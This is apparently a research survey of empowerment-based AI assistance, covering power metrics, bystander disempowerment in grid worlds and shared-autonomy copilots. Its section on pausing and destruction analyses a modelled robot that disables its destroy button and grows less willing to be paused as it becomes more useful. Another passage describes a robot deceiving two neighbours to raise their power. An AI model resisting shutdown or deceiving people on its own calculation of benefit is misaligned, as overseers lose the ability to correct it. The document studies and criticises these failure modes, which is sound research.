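In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell applies the argument to AI systems far more capable than people. He claims that such a system would not need a detailed model of human values, because it could empower people and let them pursue their values themselves. He reasons that plans for very different goals become more alike as the planner gives more weight to the distant future. In the limit, he argues, a plan that maximises a person's power is also the best plan for a wide class of values the person might have.

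This is plausible for the early part of a long plan but much less plausible for the whole plan, because the person eventually has to use the power. Suppose savings grow by 5% a year and the saver's discount factor is 0.99. Spending the money a year later is then worth 1.05 × 0.99 ≈ 1.04 times as much, so waiting another year is always better, and a saver who follows this rule never buys anything. In the discussion below the essay, Charlie Steiner objected that an AI trying to empower people would want them to accumulate resources but not spend them.

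Cannell largely accepts this. He says that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people value, hence the "almost" in his title, and he would use a learned model of human values for the short term. This concedes more than "almost" suggests, because the system would still need to learn what people want, and the designer would have to decide where the short term ends. One commenter pointed out that a cutoff that comes too early would make the assistant short-sighted, while one that comes too late would mean it never lets people spend their money.

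The same commenter cited the hovering copilot as evidence that control is unsafe to maximise. Cannell replied that the game is too short for the argument to apply. If the lander had limited fuel, and the pilot could live for years after touching down, landing safely would maximise the pilot's control. He also described a grid experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant with a short planning horizon stopped its leader from entering a tunnel with few options. With a longer horizon, the assistant got out of the way, and the leader could reach a reward at the end of the tunnel.

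A longer horizon removes the reward for hovering in some cases. If the pilot can walk to any of eight places after landing, each step on the ground is worth 3 bits, compared with 1.58 bits in the air. But the longer horizon can also favour one pad over another. If one pad has eight places around it and another has only two, the assistant gains 2 more bits per step by steering towards the first, even if the pilot wants the second.

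Other objections in the discussion concern people who knowingly accept fewer options for a while, such as tourists in a submarine or protesters who let others tie them to a tree. Cannell answers that the tourists exchange money for knowledge and a good story, which increases their social influence. Perhaps it does, but an assistant would have to measure that influence before it could recognise the trip as a gain. If any choice can count as an exchange of one kind of power for another, the theory gives the assistant little guidance about which choices to support. Cannell does accept one clear counterexample, an expensive meal that someone eats alone at home.

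The commenter JenniferRM asked what such an AI would do if a person decided, after centuries of good life, to die. Cannell replied that an AI that maximised only this person's power would never want them to give up. He counts this in favour of empowerment, because he thinks an ideally aligned system would also prevent suicide. Suicidal thinking, he argues, comes from suffering that most people would rather end in another way. Another commenter noted that several countries permit euthanasia. The disagreement is about whether a person's present decision should count, or the one they would make in better circumstances, and no measure of control can settle it.

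The objection that I find hardest for the proposal to meet concerns changes to what people want.

One comment compares human values to rivers that start in different places and all run into the same ocean. An AI that maximises people's power has a reason to make them want power for its own sake, whatever they wanted before. Cannell responds that the AI would have to preserve the identity of the people it empowers and would have no incentive to change their long-term values, though it might change how much they discount the future. He is right about the incentive at any single moment, since channel capacity does not depend on what a person wants. But a person who intends to use up their power will have less of it later, so an assistant that maximises total capacity over time gains by weakening that intention.

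Following people's intentions does not avoid the problem either. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023), Mitelut and colleagues argue that the AI system itself can be one of the causes of a person's intentions. They simulate interactions with truthful, non-coercive systems and conclude that agency needs protection in its own right because human well-being depends on it. They also warn that people's feeling of having caused something can be wrong, and that AI systems could learn to exploit such errors. These arguments give a reason to care about control even when the assistant knows the goal. They also suggest that the number of states a person can reach is a poor measure of agency, because it ignores how the person came to choose among them.

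### Counting the goals a user can attain

The measure of control that Heitzig and Potham propose depends on goals but does not require the assistant to estimate which one the user has. They define a goal g as a set of states in which the user would have what they want. The user's ability to attain it from state s is

C_g(s) = 1 if s is in g,

C_g(s) = γ_h × (expected value of C_g at the next step) if it is not,

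and zero if the episode ends outside g. The expectation assumes that the user pursues g and that the assistant follows its actual policy. The discount factor γ_h is below 1, so C_g is the probability of attaining the goal, reduced for delay. The user's individual power is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C_g(s)^ζ,

summed over all the goals the user might have. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 and gives extra weight to goals that the user can attain reliably. Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of axioms, such as that an unreachable goal adds nothing and that two certain outcomes are better than two coin tosses. The axioms do not fix ζ, but they argue for a value of 2.

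If a user can reach any of k goals with certainty and without delay, individual power I and channel capacity both equal log₂ k. The measures differ when actions are unreliable. Suppose each of four doors leads to its own room 90% of the time and otherwise to one of the other three rooms at random, and the user gets only one try. If only the rooms count as goals, individual power is log₂ (4 × 0.9²) = 1.70 bits, more than the 1.58 bits of three reliable doors. The channel capacity of the four unreliable doors is only 1.37 bits, less than that of the three reliable ones. At ζ = 3, the individual power of the four doors also falls below that of the three reliable doors, to 1.54 bits.

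The new measure addresses the worst case of hovering, in which the copilot never lets the pilot land. C_g is then zero for every pad, so the pilot has no power over where to land. Delay also lowers the measure. With γ_h = 0.9 and ζ = 2, each step of delay removes 0.30 bits, so a five-step delay reduces the value of three pads from 1.58 bits to 0.06. The copilot may still have some reason to wait, because the pilot can no longer choose a pad after touchdown. Heitzig and Potham make the same point about irreversible commands in general.

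Unusual goals get less protection. If a user could attain 1,000 goals with certainty, blocking one of them would reduce their power by only log₂(1,000/999) ≈ 0.0014 bits. An assistant that treats having a child as one of those 1,000 goals would therefore score almost as well if it obstructed that goal, and may score better if parenthood would make many other goals harder to attain. Giving more weight to the goals the user probably has would help, but it would require goal inference.

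The designer also has to choose the set of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this can distort the measure, because some goals come in many more variants than others. They suggest treating every state as a possible goal. But each state describes the whole situation, so adding a lamp with 256 brightness levels to the description multiplies the number of possible goals by 256, while adding a door that is open or shut only doubles it. The measure therefore depends on the choice of state description as much as empowerment does.

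### Large menus, mistakes and dangerous tools

Heitzig and Potham then work out how a robot that follows their objective would behave in several toy models. They do not train such a robot in this work.

In one model, the robot decides how many options to offer a noisily rational user. Each of k options leads to a different result, and the user picks the one they want with probability

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

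where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Individual power is log₂ k + ζ log₂ C. Adding options increases the first term and reduces the second, and the two effects balance at

k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

For β = 3 and ζ = 2, this gives about 19 options.

| Options | Chance of picking the intended one | Individual power (bits) | Channel capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 | 2.32 |
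| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |

A menu of 100 options gives this user less power than a menu of five, even though channel capacity keeps rising as options are added. But with the supposedly ideal menu of 19, the user picks the wrong option almost half the time, which few people would be happy with. At ζ = 3, the ideal menu has nine or ten options, and the user succeeds about 70% of the time. The ideal menu has about 6 options at β = 2 and 54 at β = 4, so a modest error in the model of the user greatly changes the ideal size. The model also leaves out that real menus can group or sort their options.

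A second model concerns mistaken commands. The user wants one of two irreversible actions but gives the wrong command with probability ε. The robot acts after k matching commands, meaning the original order and k − 1 confirmations. If they don't match, the procedure starts again. The user's ability to get the action they want is

C = γ_h^k (1 − ε)^k / [1 − γ_h^k (1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k)].

With ε = 0.1 and γ_h = 0.99, C is 0.891 if the robot obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. The robot therefore asks once, which reduces the chance of carrying out the wrong action from 10% to 1.2%. If delay matters more (γ_h = 0.9), C is 0.81 without a confirmation and 0.77 with one, so the robot obeys immediately. It also has no reason to ask if ε is 0.5, because the confirmations would be as random as the commands. A robot that maximized channel capacity would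 have no reason to ask in any of these cases, because channel capacity counts a mistaken command as an action like any other.

Heitzig and Potham also prove that, under some conditions, the robot does best to commit publicly to what it would have done anyway, because a user who knows how the robot will respond can plan better. The proof assumes a single, perfectly rational user and a robot that can make binding commitments about its whole policy. A real robot could communicate much less. If it had only a few buttons to label, it would choose their behaviours to suit as many of the user's possible goals as it could.

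Heitzig and Potham predict, but have not proved, that the robot will provide a dangerous tool only if it believes the user will most probably not come to harm. How much risk it accepts depends on how it adds up power over time. Suppose a power saw gives a user half a bit more power, but an injury would leave them 2 bits below where they started. A robot that maximised average power would hand over the saw unless the chance of injury exceeded 20%. Under the simplest version of Heitzig and Potham's objective for a single user, the robot instead minimises the discounted sum of 2^(−cI), where I is the user's power in bits and c sets how strongly the robot avoids low power. With c = 1, the limit falls to about 9%, which most people would still consider far too high for a saw.

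### Pausing, destruction and false beliefs

The objective also affects whether people can switch the robot off. In another toy model, the robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. Each enabled button gives the user another choice, which adds one bit of power, but the user loses the robot's help while it is paused and loses it permanently if they destroy it. Heitzig and Potham find that the robot will usually enable the pause button and disable the destroy button. In their example, the user has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot enables the pause button only if it expects the user to pause it in fewer than about one step in eleven.

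This limit is probably too generous. The proof uses the number of bits directly, whereas the paper's general equations use 2 to the power of that number. With the general equations and c = 1, the robot allows pausing only if the chance of a pause at each step is below

1 / [γ_r (2^d − 1)],

where d is the number of bits its help adds and γ_r is its own discount factor. With γ_r = 0.99, the limit is 14% if the robot adds 3 bits, but only about 0.1% if it adds 10. The more useful the robot is, the less willing it is to let people pause it.

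Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, because it occurs only when the robot calculates that it will increase human power. But people are most likely to need a destroy button when the robot's measurements are wrong, and the robot uses those same measurements to decide whether to disable the button. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will break down or start reducing human power, mainly to stop people from becoming too dependent on the robot. This assumption might also give the robot a reason to keep the destroy button, but they do not prove that it would.

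Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that the robot might deceive people. Suppose two neighbours would each help to repair a shared path if they expected the other to help, but each correctly expects the other to do nothing. The robot could increase what they can achieve by making each believe the other will help. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising differences between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts.

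All these calculations require a model of how people would act if they had each possible goal. Goal inference uses the same kind of model to infer a person's goal from their actions, whereas Heitzig and Potham's robot uses it to estimate what the person could achieve under each goal. The robot can therefore avoid choosing the wrong goal, but it can still go wrong if it misunderstands the person. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, which they compare to wishful thinking. For example, a robot that overestimated how well people handle large menus could offer far too many options and still calculate that it had increased their power.

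## Effects on people the assistant does not serve

An assistant that increases its user's control can reduce someone else's. A nurse's robot that clears a path for the nurse might leave a trolley in front of a patient's door. If the robot's reward depends only on the nurse, it has no reason to move the trolley again. Yang and colleagues call this effect bystander disempowerment.

### Measuring the loss

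They measure it with effective empowerment, the influence that a person's usual actions have on later states. Let J_B be the bystander's effective empowerment summed over an episode, with later steps discounted. The disempowerment that an assistant causes is

D = J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant),

where both assistants work in the same environment with the same people. If the bystander has an average of 1.2 bits per step with the reference assistant and 0.9 with the trained one, D is 15 bits over 50 steps, ignoring discounting. Any value above zero counts as disempowerment.

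Older measures of side effects, such as relative reachability, compare which states remain accessible. If an assistant took over a lift's buttons and sent it to floors at random, a bystander would lose influence, but every floor would still be accessible, so these measures would not detect the loss.

Yang and colleagues also state a theorem about when an assistant disempowers a bystander. A trade-off action leaves the user with more present and future empowerment, and the bystander with less, than the reference assistant would on average. According to the theorem, the bystander loses overall if the trained assistant takes such actions sufficiently more often than the reference assistant does and gains elsewhere don't offset the loss.

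Suppose an assistant must choose once between pushing a box into a corridor and stepping aside. Pushing leaves the user with 2 bits of empowerment and the bystander with 1, while stepping aside leaves the user with 1.9 and the bystander with 2. A reference assistant that chooses at random leaves the user with 1.95 bits on average and the bystander with 1.5. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment always pushes, because the bystander's loss doesn't affect its reward. It gives the user 0.05 bits more than the reference assistant does, and the bystander 0.5 bits less.

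In longer episodes the theorem can count the same loss several times. Suppose a box blocks the bystander for the last ten steps of an episode and lowers their empowerment by 1 bit at each step, for a total loss of 10 bits. At each of the first six of those steps, the bystander's total over the remaining steps is at least 5 bits lower than it could be. If the assistant keeps the box there by repeating an action that the reference assistant never takes, the theorem can count 5 bits for each of the six steps, or 30 bits. An earlier gain of 20 bits would outweigh the actual loss of 10 bits but not the counted loss of 30. The theorem's condition therefore doesn't guarantee disempowerment, although the mechanism it describes is plausible.

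### Disempower-Grid

To find out how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of 5×5 grid worlds with a simulated user, bystander and assistant. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal square, earn one point on arrival and get a new goal at random. Only the assistant can move the boxes that block their way.

The assistant comes in four versions. The least capable has a body and can only push adjacent boxes, and another can also pull them. A third has no body and can move any box in the grid, and the most capable can also freeze the bystander for a few steps. Yang and colleagues trained each version on 100 generated layouts with two objectives, the user's effective empowerment and what they call goal inference. But the goal-inference assistant receives the user's goal directly and learns to help the user reach it, so the comparison leaves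 out any harm from guessing the goal wrongly.

Depending on its capability, the assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts under the empowerment objective and in 49% to 96% under the goal-based objective. Knowing the user's goal therefore does not prevent the harm. The rates did not rise steadily with capability.

The difference between the objectives was statistically significant only for the two more capable assistants. There may also be a moderate difference with the other two, because with 100 layouts per condition, two rates near 50% have to differ by about 14 percentage points to be significant in the chi-square test that Yang and colleagues used. That test treats the results as separate samples, and a test that compared the objectives layout by layout could detect smaller differences.

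The paper's conclusion has changed since the first version, from November 2025, which presented disempowerment as a problem for goal-agnostic assistance. That version tested only goal-agnostic objectives, mostly in layouts that Yang and colleagues had designed by hand. The July 2026 revision added the theorem, the generated layouts and the goal-based objective, which did more harm.

### How the bystander loses control

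An assistant with a body can keep everyone else off a goal square by standing on it. It can also create a bottleneck. In one hand-designed layout, the assistant pushed a box sideways and shut the bystander in a hallway, although stepping aside without touching the box would have helped the user just as much. The assistant could have pulled the box back later, but it never did because this would not have increased its reward.

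Yang and colleagues made 110 versions of this layout by changing the positions of the goal and a key. The empowerment-maximising assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant could not push the box there. The conflict arose more from the shape of the space than from the two people's goals, and it persisted when those goals differed.

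An assistant can also disempower a bystander by leaving them trapped. A random assistant sometimes moves the box that confines the bystander, while a trained assistant may have no reason to go near it. Because the random assistant is the baseline, this counts as a loss even if the trained assistant never touches the box.

Freezing is the most direct way for the assistant to reduce a bystander's empowerment. A frozen bystander ends up on the same square whatever they try to do, and in the revised experiments a freeze lasts as long as the period over which the program measures empowerment. One freeze therefore reduces the bystander's measured empowerment to zero. In the first version of the paper, an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment learned to freeze the bystander increasingly often during training.

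The goal-based assistant froze the bystander more often than the empowerment-maximising one did, plausibly because moving more boxes gains it little once the user has a clear route, while freezing the bystander keeps them from wandering into that route. Under the empowerment objective, moving another box can still open more squares to the user, and a bystander frozen nearby is another obstacle.

### What the percentages measure

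Yang and colleagues treat a uniformly random assistant as the case of no assistance, but it moves boxes into and out of people's way and, where freezing is possible, sometimes freezes the bystander. Compared with it, the trained assistant could look harmless because it obstructs the bystander less, or harmful because it frees them less often. An assistant that stood still, or no assistant, would be a more natural baseline.

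The definition also sets no minimum size for a loss. Even if a trained assistant had no systematic effect on the bystander, sampling error could produce a small loss in up to half of the layouts. The rates under the empowerment objective are all 56% or lower, so they don't show by themselves that the assistant tends to harm bystanders. The 96% rate under the goal-based objective is far too high to be chance. The sizes of the losses would be more informative than their frequency.

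The layouts are atypical of shared spaces because the program that generates them puts the user in a spot with few exits, blocks those exits with boxes and keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path. The assistant therefore has to move boxes to help the user at all, and the bystander starts with a clear route that those boxes could block.

The simulated people are so predictable that their true effective empowerment would be close to zero, so the program uses an approximation instead. It has the person try each possible first action equally often, moves everyone, including the assistant, at random for the rest of a three-step horizon, and measures how much the first action affects where the person ends up. The estimate therefore reflects where the assistant has left itself and the boxes, but not what it would do next. An assistant that stepped in front of the bystander every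 time they tried to pass would score as less obstructive than it is.

Three steps is also short in a grid whose opposite corners are eight steps apart. A box that blocks the bystander's only exit, four steps away, does not affect the measure until the bystander gets closer.

Finally, the simulated bystander never adapts. A real person might take another route, stop using the corridor or ask the assistant to move. Yang and colleagues chose fixed behaviour to isolate the assistant's effect, and they acknowledge that people may respond differently to repeated obstruction.

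### Rewarding control for both people

One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's effective empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in the 106 variants of the hallway layout where the assistant had disempowered the bystander. They report that the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the other 48%. However, an appendix to the paper's first version counts 51 layouts with a rise (48%) and 55 without (52%), so the two percentages may have been swapped.

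Where the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment, the resulting level was only 2.1% higher than with a random assistant. Elsewhere it was 0.6% lower, within the margin of error. The bystander reached more goals than under the user-only objective, and the user reached significantly fewer. In the original hallway layout, both people still did better than with a random assistant. Whether the user's loss is acceptable depends on whom the assistant is supposed to serve, and Yang and colleagues leave that question open.

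The joint objective also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which is harder in a crowd. A plain sum gives each bit of empowerment the same weight, no matter who has it. Taking a bystander's last bit would therefore increase the sum if a user who already had ten bits gained 1.1 more.

### Protecting the person with least power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), the robot's objective is designed so that it won't concentrate power in a few hands. Heitzig and Potham develop the idea further in their later work on a fair objective. They start from each person's individual power I, which measures how many possible goals that person can attain and how reliably, and combine the values as

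P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

summed over all people. The parameter ξ is greater than zero and sets how strongly the objective favours people with little power. Each person adds 2^(−ξI) to the sum, which is large when their power is low and approaches zero when it is high. The table compares P with a plain sum for two people at ξ = 1.

| User (bits) | Bystander (bits) | Plain sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
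| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | −0.09 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −0.001 |

Giving the user and the bystander one bit of power each ranks above giving the user ten bits and the bystander none. No gain for the user could reverse this ranking, because a bystander with zero power already adds 1 to the sum.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. People's identities must not matter, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their order must count as an improvement, and adding an all-powerful person must leave P unchanged. They also prove a limit on trade-offs. If everyone affected starts with 1 bit, no gain for k other people can justify reducing one person to zero, provided that

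k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

At ξ = 1 this protects a person against the interests of one other, and at ξ = 3 against seven. The earlier paper recommends ξ of at least 1 to protect a person's "last" bit of power, but this protection is weak in a large group. At ξ = 1, raising two others from 1 bit to slightly more than 2 bits each outweighs the loss of that last bit, and so does raising a hundred others from 1 bit to 1.015 bits each. Ruling out every such trade requires ξ of at least 6.7 against a hundred people and about 20 against a million.

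The objective can favour unequal shares. If power rises in proportion to resources, the robot splits them equally between two people. But a single wheelchair gives 3 bits of power to a person who has all of it and none to two people who each have half. The robot therefore gives the whole wheelchair to one person, because this yields P = −0.17, compared with −1 for an equal split.

Comparing people also makes measurement errors more serious. If every state counts as a possible goal, a lamp with 256 brightness levels can add 8 bits to the measured power of the person who controls it. At ξ = 1, that person adds only 1/256 as much to the sum as before, and the robot gives much less weight to their other losses. A bystander could lose protection because the designer described their surroundings in more detail.

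### Whom to empower

The formula treats the user like everyone else, so a personal robot that maximised P might leave its owner to help a stranger with less power. This could be right for a public service, but few people would buy such a robot. Maximising P also wouldn't prevent every loss that Yang and colleagues count. If a trapped user has 0 bits and the bystander has 2, an action that frees the user to 1.5 bits and reduces the bystander to 1 raises P from −0.32 to 0.23. The robot would take that action unless it could free the user with less harm to the bystander.

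Heitzig and Potham also suggest using P and its long-term counterpart as a constraint on an assistant that serves one person. The assistant could infer and pursue its user's goal, but only through actions after which aggregate human power is expected to do at least as well over time as if it stayed at its present level. Because the constraint applies to the aggregate, the user's gains can still offset a bystander's losses. At ξ = 1, if the user went from 3 bits to 10, the assistant could reduce a bystander from 2 bits to about 1.42.

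The constraint can also be too strict. If the assistant briefly blocks a corridor and then restores everything as it was, the temporary loss violates the constraint unless a later gain makes up for it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that constraints of this kind may leave the assistant with no permitted action. They have not tested the constraint or the aggregate in experiments.

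## Copilots trained by reinforcement learning on user input

A copilot can also learn from whether the user succeeds, without measuring how much control the user has. Reddy and colleagues built such a copilot for *Lunar Lander*, and Du and colleagues later added their empowerment bonus to it. The copilot cannot see the landing site, so it has to use the player's commands to work out where to fly.

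### Learning without a goal set

At each step, the copilot's neural network receives the lander's state and the player's current command as one list of numbers. It treats the command like another sensor reading.

The reward adds the general part to the feedback on each flight:

R = R_general + R_feedback.

In the game, R_general penalises speed and tilt at every step, because both are dangerous wherever the player wants to land. R_feedback is a large positive number for landing at the right site and a large negative number for crashing or flying off the screen. The copilot has no formula for R_feedback and only receives the number, so a user could reward results that are easy to recognise but hard to define.

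Reddy and colleagues trained the network with deep Q-learning. Q(s, u, a) is the total future reward the copilot can expect if it takes action a in state s while the user gives command u. For each recorded step, the program computes a target,

y = r + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′),

where r is the reward for the step, s′ and u′ are the next state and command, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. If the step cost 1 point, the best next action is worth 50 and γ is 0.9, the target is −1 + 0.9 × 50 = 44. The program then moves its estimate towards the target. (The actual method, double Q-learning, uses one copy of the network to choose the best next action and another to value it.)

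This calculation uses only data from recorded flights. The copilot doesn't need a model of the dynamics or the player, because the recordings include the next state, which results from what the thrusters did, and the next command, which is how the player reacted. It also doesn't need a set of possible goals, because the feedback is a number regardless of what the player wanted.

The copilot still infers intent implicitly. Suppose a landing earns 100 points at the correct site and nothing elsewhere. Suppose also that, in the training flights where the player steered left from a certain position, the correct site was on the left 80% of the time and on the right otherwise. Flying left from there earns 80 points on average, and flying right earns 20. Goal inference would reach the same values by giving the left-hand site a probability of 80%, but the copilot learns the averages directly, without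 representing sites or probabilities. The goals in the training flights therefore partly replace a goal set, and a kind of site that never appeared in training has no effect on the averages.

The network takes only the current command as input. Reddy and colleagues found that this worked better for their tasks than a network with memory, though they expect inferring intent in general to require memory.

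### Choosing an action close to the command

A Q-learning agent normally takes the action with the highest value. This copilot instead discards the actions whose values are too low, then takes the remaining action closest to the user's command. Let Q′(a) be the value of action a minus the value of the worst available action, and let a* be the best action. An action survives if

Q′(a) ≥ (1 − α) Q′(a*),

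where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0 only the best action survives, and at α = 1 the copilot always obeys.

Suppose four actions have values of 10, 9, 4 and 0, and the user asks for the third. At α = 0.2 the threshold is 8, so the copilot instead takes whichever of the first two actions is more similar to the third. At α = 0.7 the threshold is 3, so the copilot does what the user asked.

In *Lunar Lander*, each action sets the steering and the main engine, and the similarity of two actions is the number of these settings they share. If the user commands "right, engine on" and the remaining actions are "left, engine off" (value 10) and "right, engine off" (value 9), the copilot chooses "right, engine off" because it matches the user's steering, despite its lower value.

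The threshold depends on how far apart the best and worst values are. With values of 10, 9.9, 9.4 and 9, a copilot at α = 0.2 would again reject the third action, although it is only 0.6 points below the best. Adding a fifth action worth −90 to the original four would lower the threshold to −10, and all four would pass. The copilot can therefore overrule harmless commands when all the actions have similar values, and allow much worse ones when some other action would be disastrous.

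### Simulated pilots

Reddy and colleagues first tested the copilot with the laggy, noisy and sensor pilots that Du and colleagues later used. The sensor pilot never fires the main engine.

| Simulated pilot | Landed alone | Landed with copilot | Crashed alone | Crashed with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0% | 6.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Laggy | 15.0% | 28.7% | 75.0% | 18.6% |
| Noisy | 15.0% | 24.0% | 70.0% | 16.0% |

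The copilot alone landed at the right site in 2.6% of flights. An unimpaired pilot that could see the flags did so in 72% without a copilot. The laggy and noisy pilots each did better with the copilot than without it, and better than the copilot did alone. But the copilot was much better at preventing crashes than at completing landings, and more than half of the laggy pilot's assisted flights ended in neither a crash nor a landing.

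Two other versions of the copilot were given the possible landing sites and estimated the pilot's intended site. One used Bayes' rule and a model of the pilot, and the other used a separate network trained to predict the site from the pilot's past commands. With the laggy pilot, both did better than the version that received only the raw command, and the Bayesian version did best. Reddy and colleagues conclude that a designer who has an approximately correct user model should use it. The grid experiments of Du and colleagues also favoured goal inference when its assumptions were correct.

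### People flying a lander and a drone

Twelve people then played 20 practice games, followed by 30 games alone and 30 with the copilot. The researchers first trained the copilot without a pilot, then continued training it on each player's games. They set α to 0.6 while the player was pressing a key and to 0 otherwise. They also strengthened the lander's legs to make the game easier.

Every player landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot. Schaff and Walter estimated from a graph that assisted players had success rates between 30% and 80%. All the assisted players both landed and crashed more often than the copilot did alone. The players said that the copilot helped them avoid crashes but behaved somewhat inconsistently, and that it steadied the lander so much that it slowed the descent.

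In a smaller study, four people flew a real drone and had to land it on a pad with its camera facing one of four objects, such as a red chair or a door. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object the person had to film. In 20 flights per condition, all four landed correctly more often with the copilot. Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal because so few people took part.

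In another test, the drone study set α to 1 whenever the person pressed a key, so the copilot never changed a command and flew the drone only when the person let go. People turned the camera towards the object, then released the keys and let the copilot fly to the pad. The copilot did not have to know which object they had chosen as long as it kept the drone facing the same way.

### The smallest correction that keeps a flight safe

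Schaff and Walter object that giving feedback after every flight may be tiring and that a copilot trained on one task needs retraining for the next. Their copilot adds a correction a_r to the user's command a_h, so that the system executes a_h + a_r. Training looks for the smallest average correction that keeps the general reward J at or above a threshold d:

minimise E‖a_r‖ subject to J ≥ d.

In the lander game, J penalises crashing, flying off the screen and, slightly, using fuel. It also encourages slow, upright flight.

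To solve this, the program minimises E‖a_r‖ + λ(d − J) and raises the weight λ while J is below d. Suppose d is 200, an average correction of 0.1 gives J = 150, and one of 0.4 gives J = 210. At λ = 0.001 the totals are 0.15 and 0.39, so the small correction has the lower total, though it is not safe enough. At λ = 0.01 the totals are 0.6 and 0.3, so the program chooses the larger correction.

The constraint applies to the average over many flights, so it does not guarantee that any single flight is safe. It also relies on the assumption that pilots want to fly slowly, so a pilot who wanted to dive would have to work against the constraint.

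Sixteen people played the lander game with this copilot and with a placebo that changed nothing. With the copilot, they landed successfully in 90% of games on average, and each participant's improvement over the placebo was significant. The 90% figure is not directly comparable with the results of Reddy and colleagues, whose lander had tougher legs and a simpler set of commands. Players also rated the copilot as more consistent than the placebo, even though the placebo followed their commands exactly.

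The same 16 people then tried to fly the lander to a point in the air, sometimes in a top corner of the screen, where the pilots used in training had no reason to go. The researchers did not retrain the copilot, and every participant again succeeded significantly more often with it than without it. This is good evidence that a copilot can help real users with a goal that was missing from its training, at least when the old and new goals both require steady flight.

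*Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) uses the same kind of correction for remotely controlled robots. It trains the copilot in simulation with a simulated user that looks up what real people did in similar situations. The copilot has no explicit model of intent, but its reward comes from completing the task, so the designer's choice of training tasks determines which corrections it learns.

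### Feedback from the users themselves

Neither user study by Reddy and colleagues relied on the pilots for feedback. In the game study, the software evaluated the landings. In the drone study, a motion-tracking system checked the drone's position, and an experimenter pressed a button if the camera faced the right object. Outside a laboratory, users would have to provide this feedback themselves, and they might do it rarely or get it wrong.

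*X2T* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) learns from feedback that takes the user no extra effort. The system helps people type without a keyboard, for instance by looking at words on a screen. It records a reward of 0 if the user deletes a word and 1 otherwise. From these rewards, a network learns the probability that the user will keep a word, given the input. The system multiplies this by the probability that an existing interface assigns to the word, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the existing interface gives "tea" 40% and "ten" 60% after a glance at the screen, but the network estimates that the user would keep "tea" 90% of the time and "ten" only 20%. The products are 0.36 and 0.12, so the system types "tea" with a probability of 75%.

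Twelve people selected words by looking at one of eight buttons. The system was more accurate than the fixed interface for ten of them, partly because the fixed interface got worse as people moved their heads and the light changed. Participants deleted wrong words and kept correct ones in 98.6% of cases.

Random errors at this rate do little harm. A word that the user wants 90% of the time would appear right 88.9% of the time. Systematic errors are worse, because a user who never corrects a wrong plural teaches the system to keep typing it. The participants were typing set sentences, and people may be less careful with their own messages.

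X2T treats the eight buttons as candidates and gives each a probability. It therefore infers the intended word, although it learns how to do so from feedback and has no fixed model of the user.

Feedback comes much less often with a robot arm than with typing, because one attempt at a task takes many movements. *ASHA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by training in two stages. First, a simulated arm practises many tasks by itself, such as pressing different light switches, and learns to represent each task as three numbers. A person then controls the arm by gaze and presses a button after each attempt to report success or failure.

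After a success, the program takes where the switch or bottle ended up as the user's goal. It works out how the trained arm should have moved towards that goal at every step, and trains the interface to produce those movements from the user's gaze. It also applies this goal to the failed attempts just before the success, so one success can supply the goal for several failures, provided the user was attempting the same task throughout. If someone fails three times at one switch, gives up and then presses another, the program trains on the wrong goal for all three failures.

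In tests with simulated users, the full method succeeded in 83% of attempts with switches and 79% with bottles. Without relabelled failures, the rates fell to 54% and 55%. An ordinary reinforcement learning method trained from scratch never succeeded in 100 attempts.

Twelve real users spent about 11 minutes on each task. Most did better than with an interface that the researchers had calibrated once and did not update, and they felt more in control. The arm was still simulated. The method also needs a designer to choose the practice tasks and write a reward for each, so the designer supplies much of the information about goals before the user starts.

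### Copilots for brain–computer interfaces

A cap of electrodes can pick up brain activity without surgery, but the signal is noisy, which makes precise control hard. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, added one copilot for a computer cursor and another for a robot arm. They say both infer goals, arguing that people usually choose among a finite number of targets, such as buttons on a screen or objects on a table. Without such targets, as in free drawing, the system works like an ordinary brain–computer interface.

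Only the cursor copilot was trained by reinforcement learning. It learned from simulated signals to move the cursor towards one of a known set of targets. The arm copilot follows a fixed rule. A camera finds the blocks and the crosses that mark where they should go, and the arm picks up or puts down a block when the user brings the arm within 2.54 cm of a suitable block or cross.

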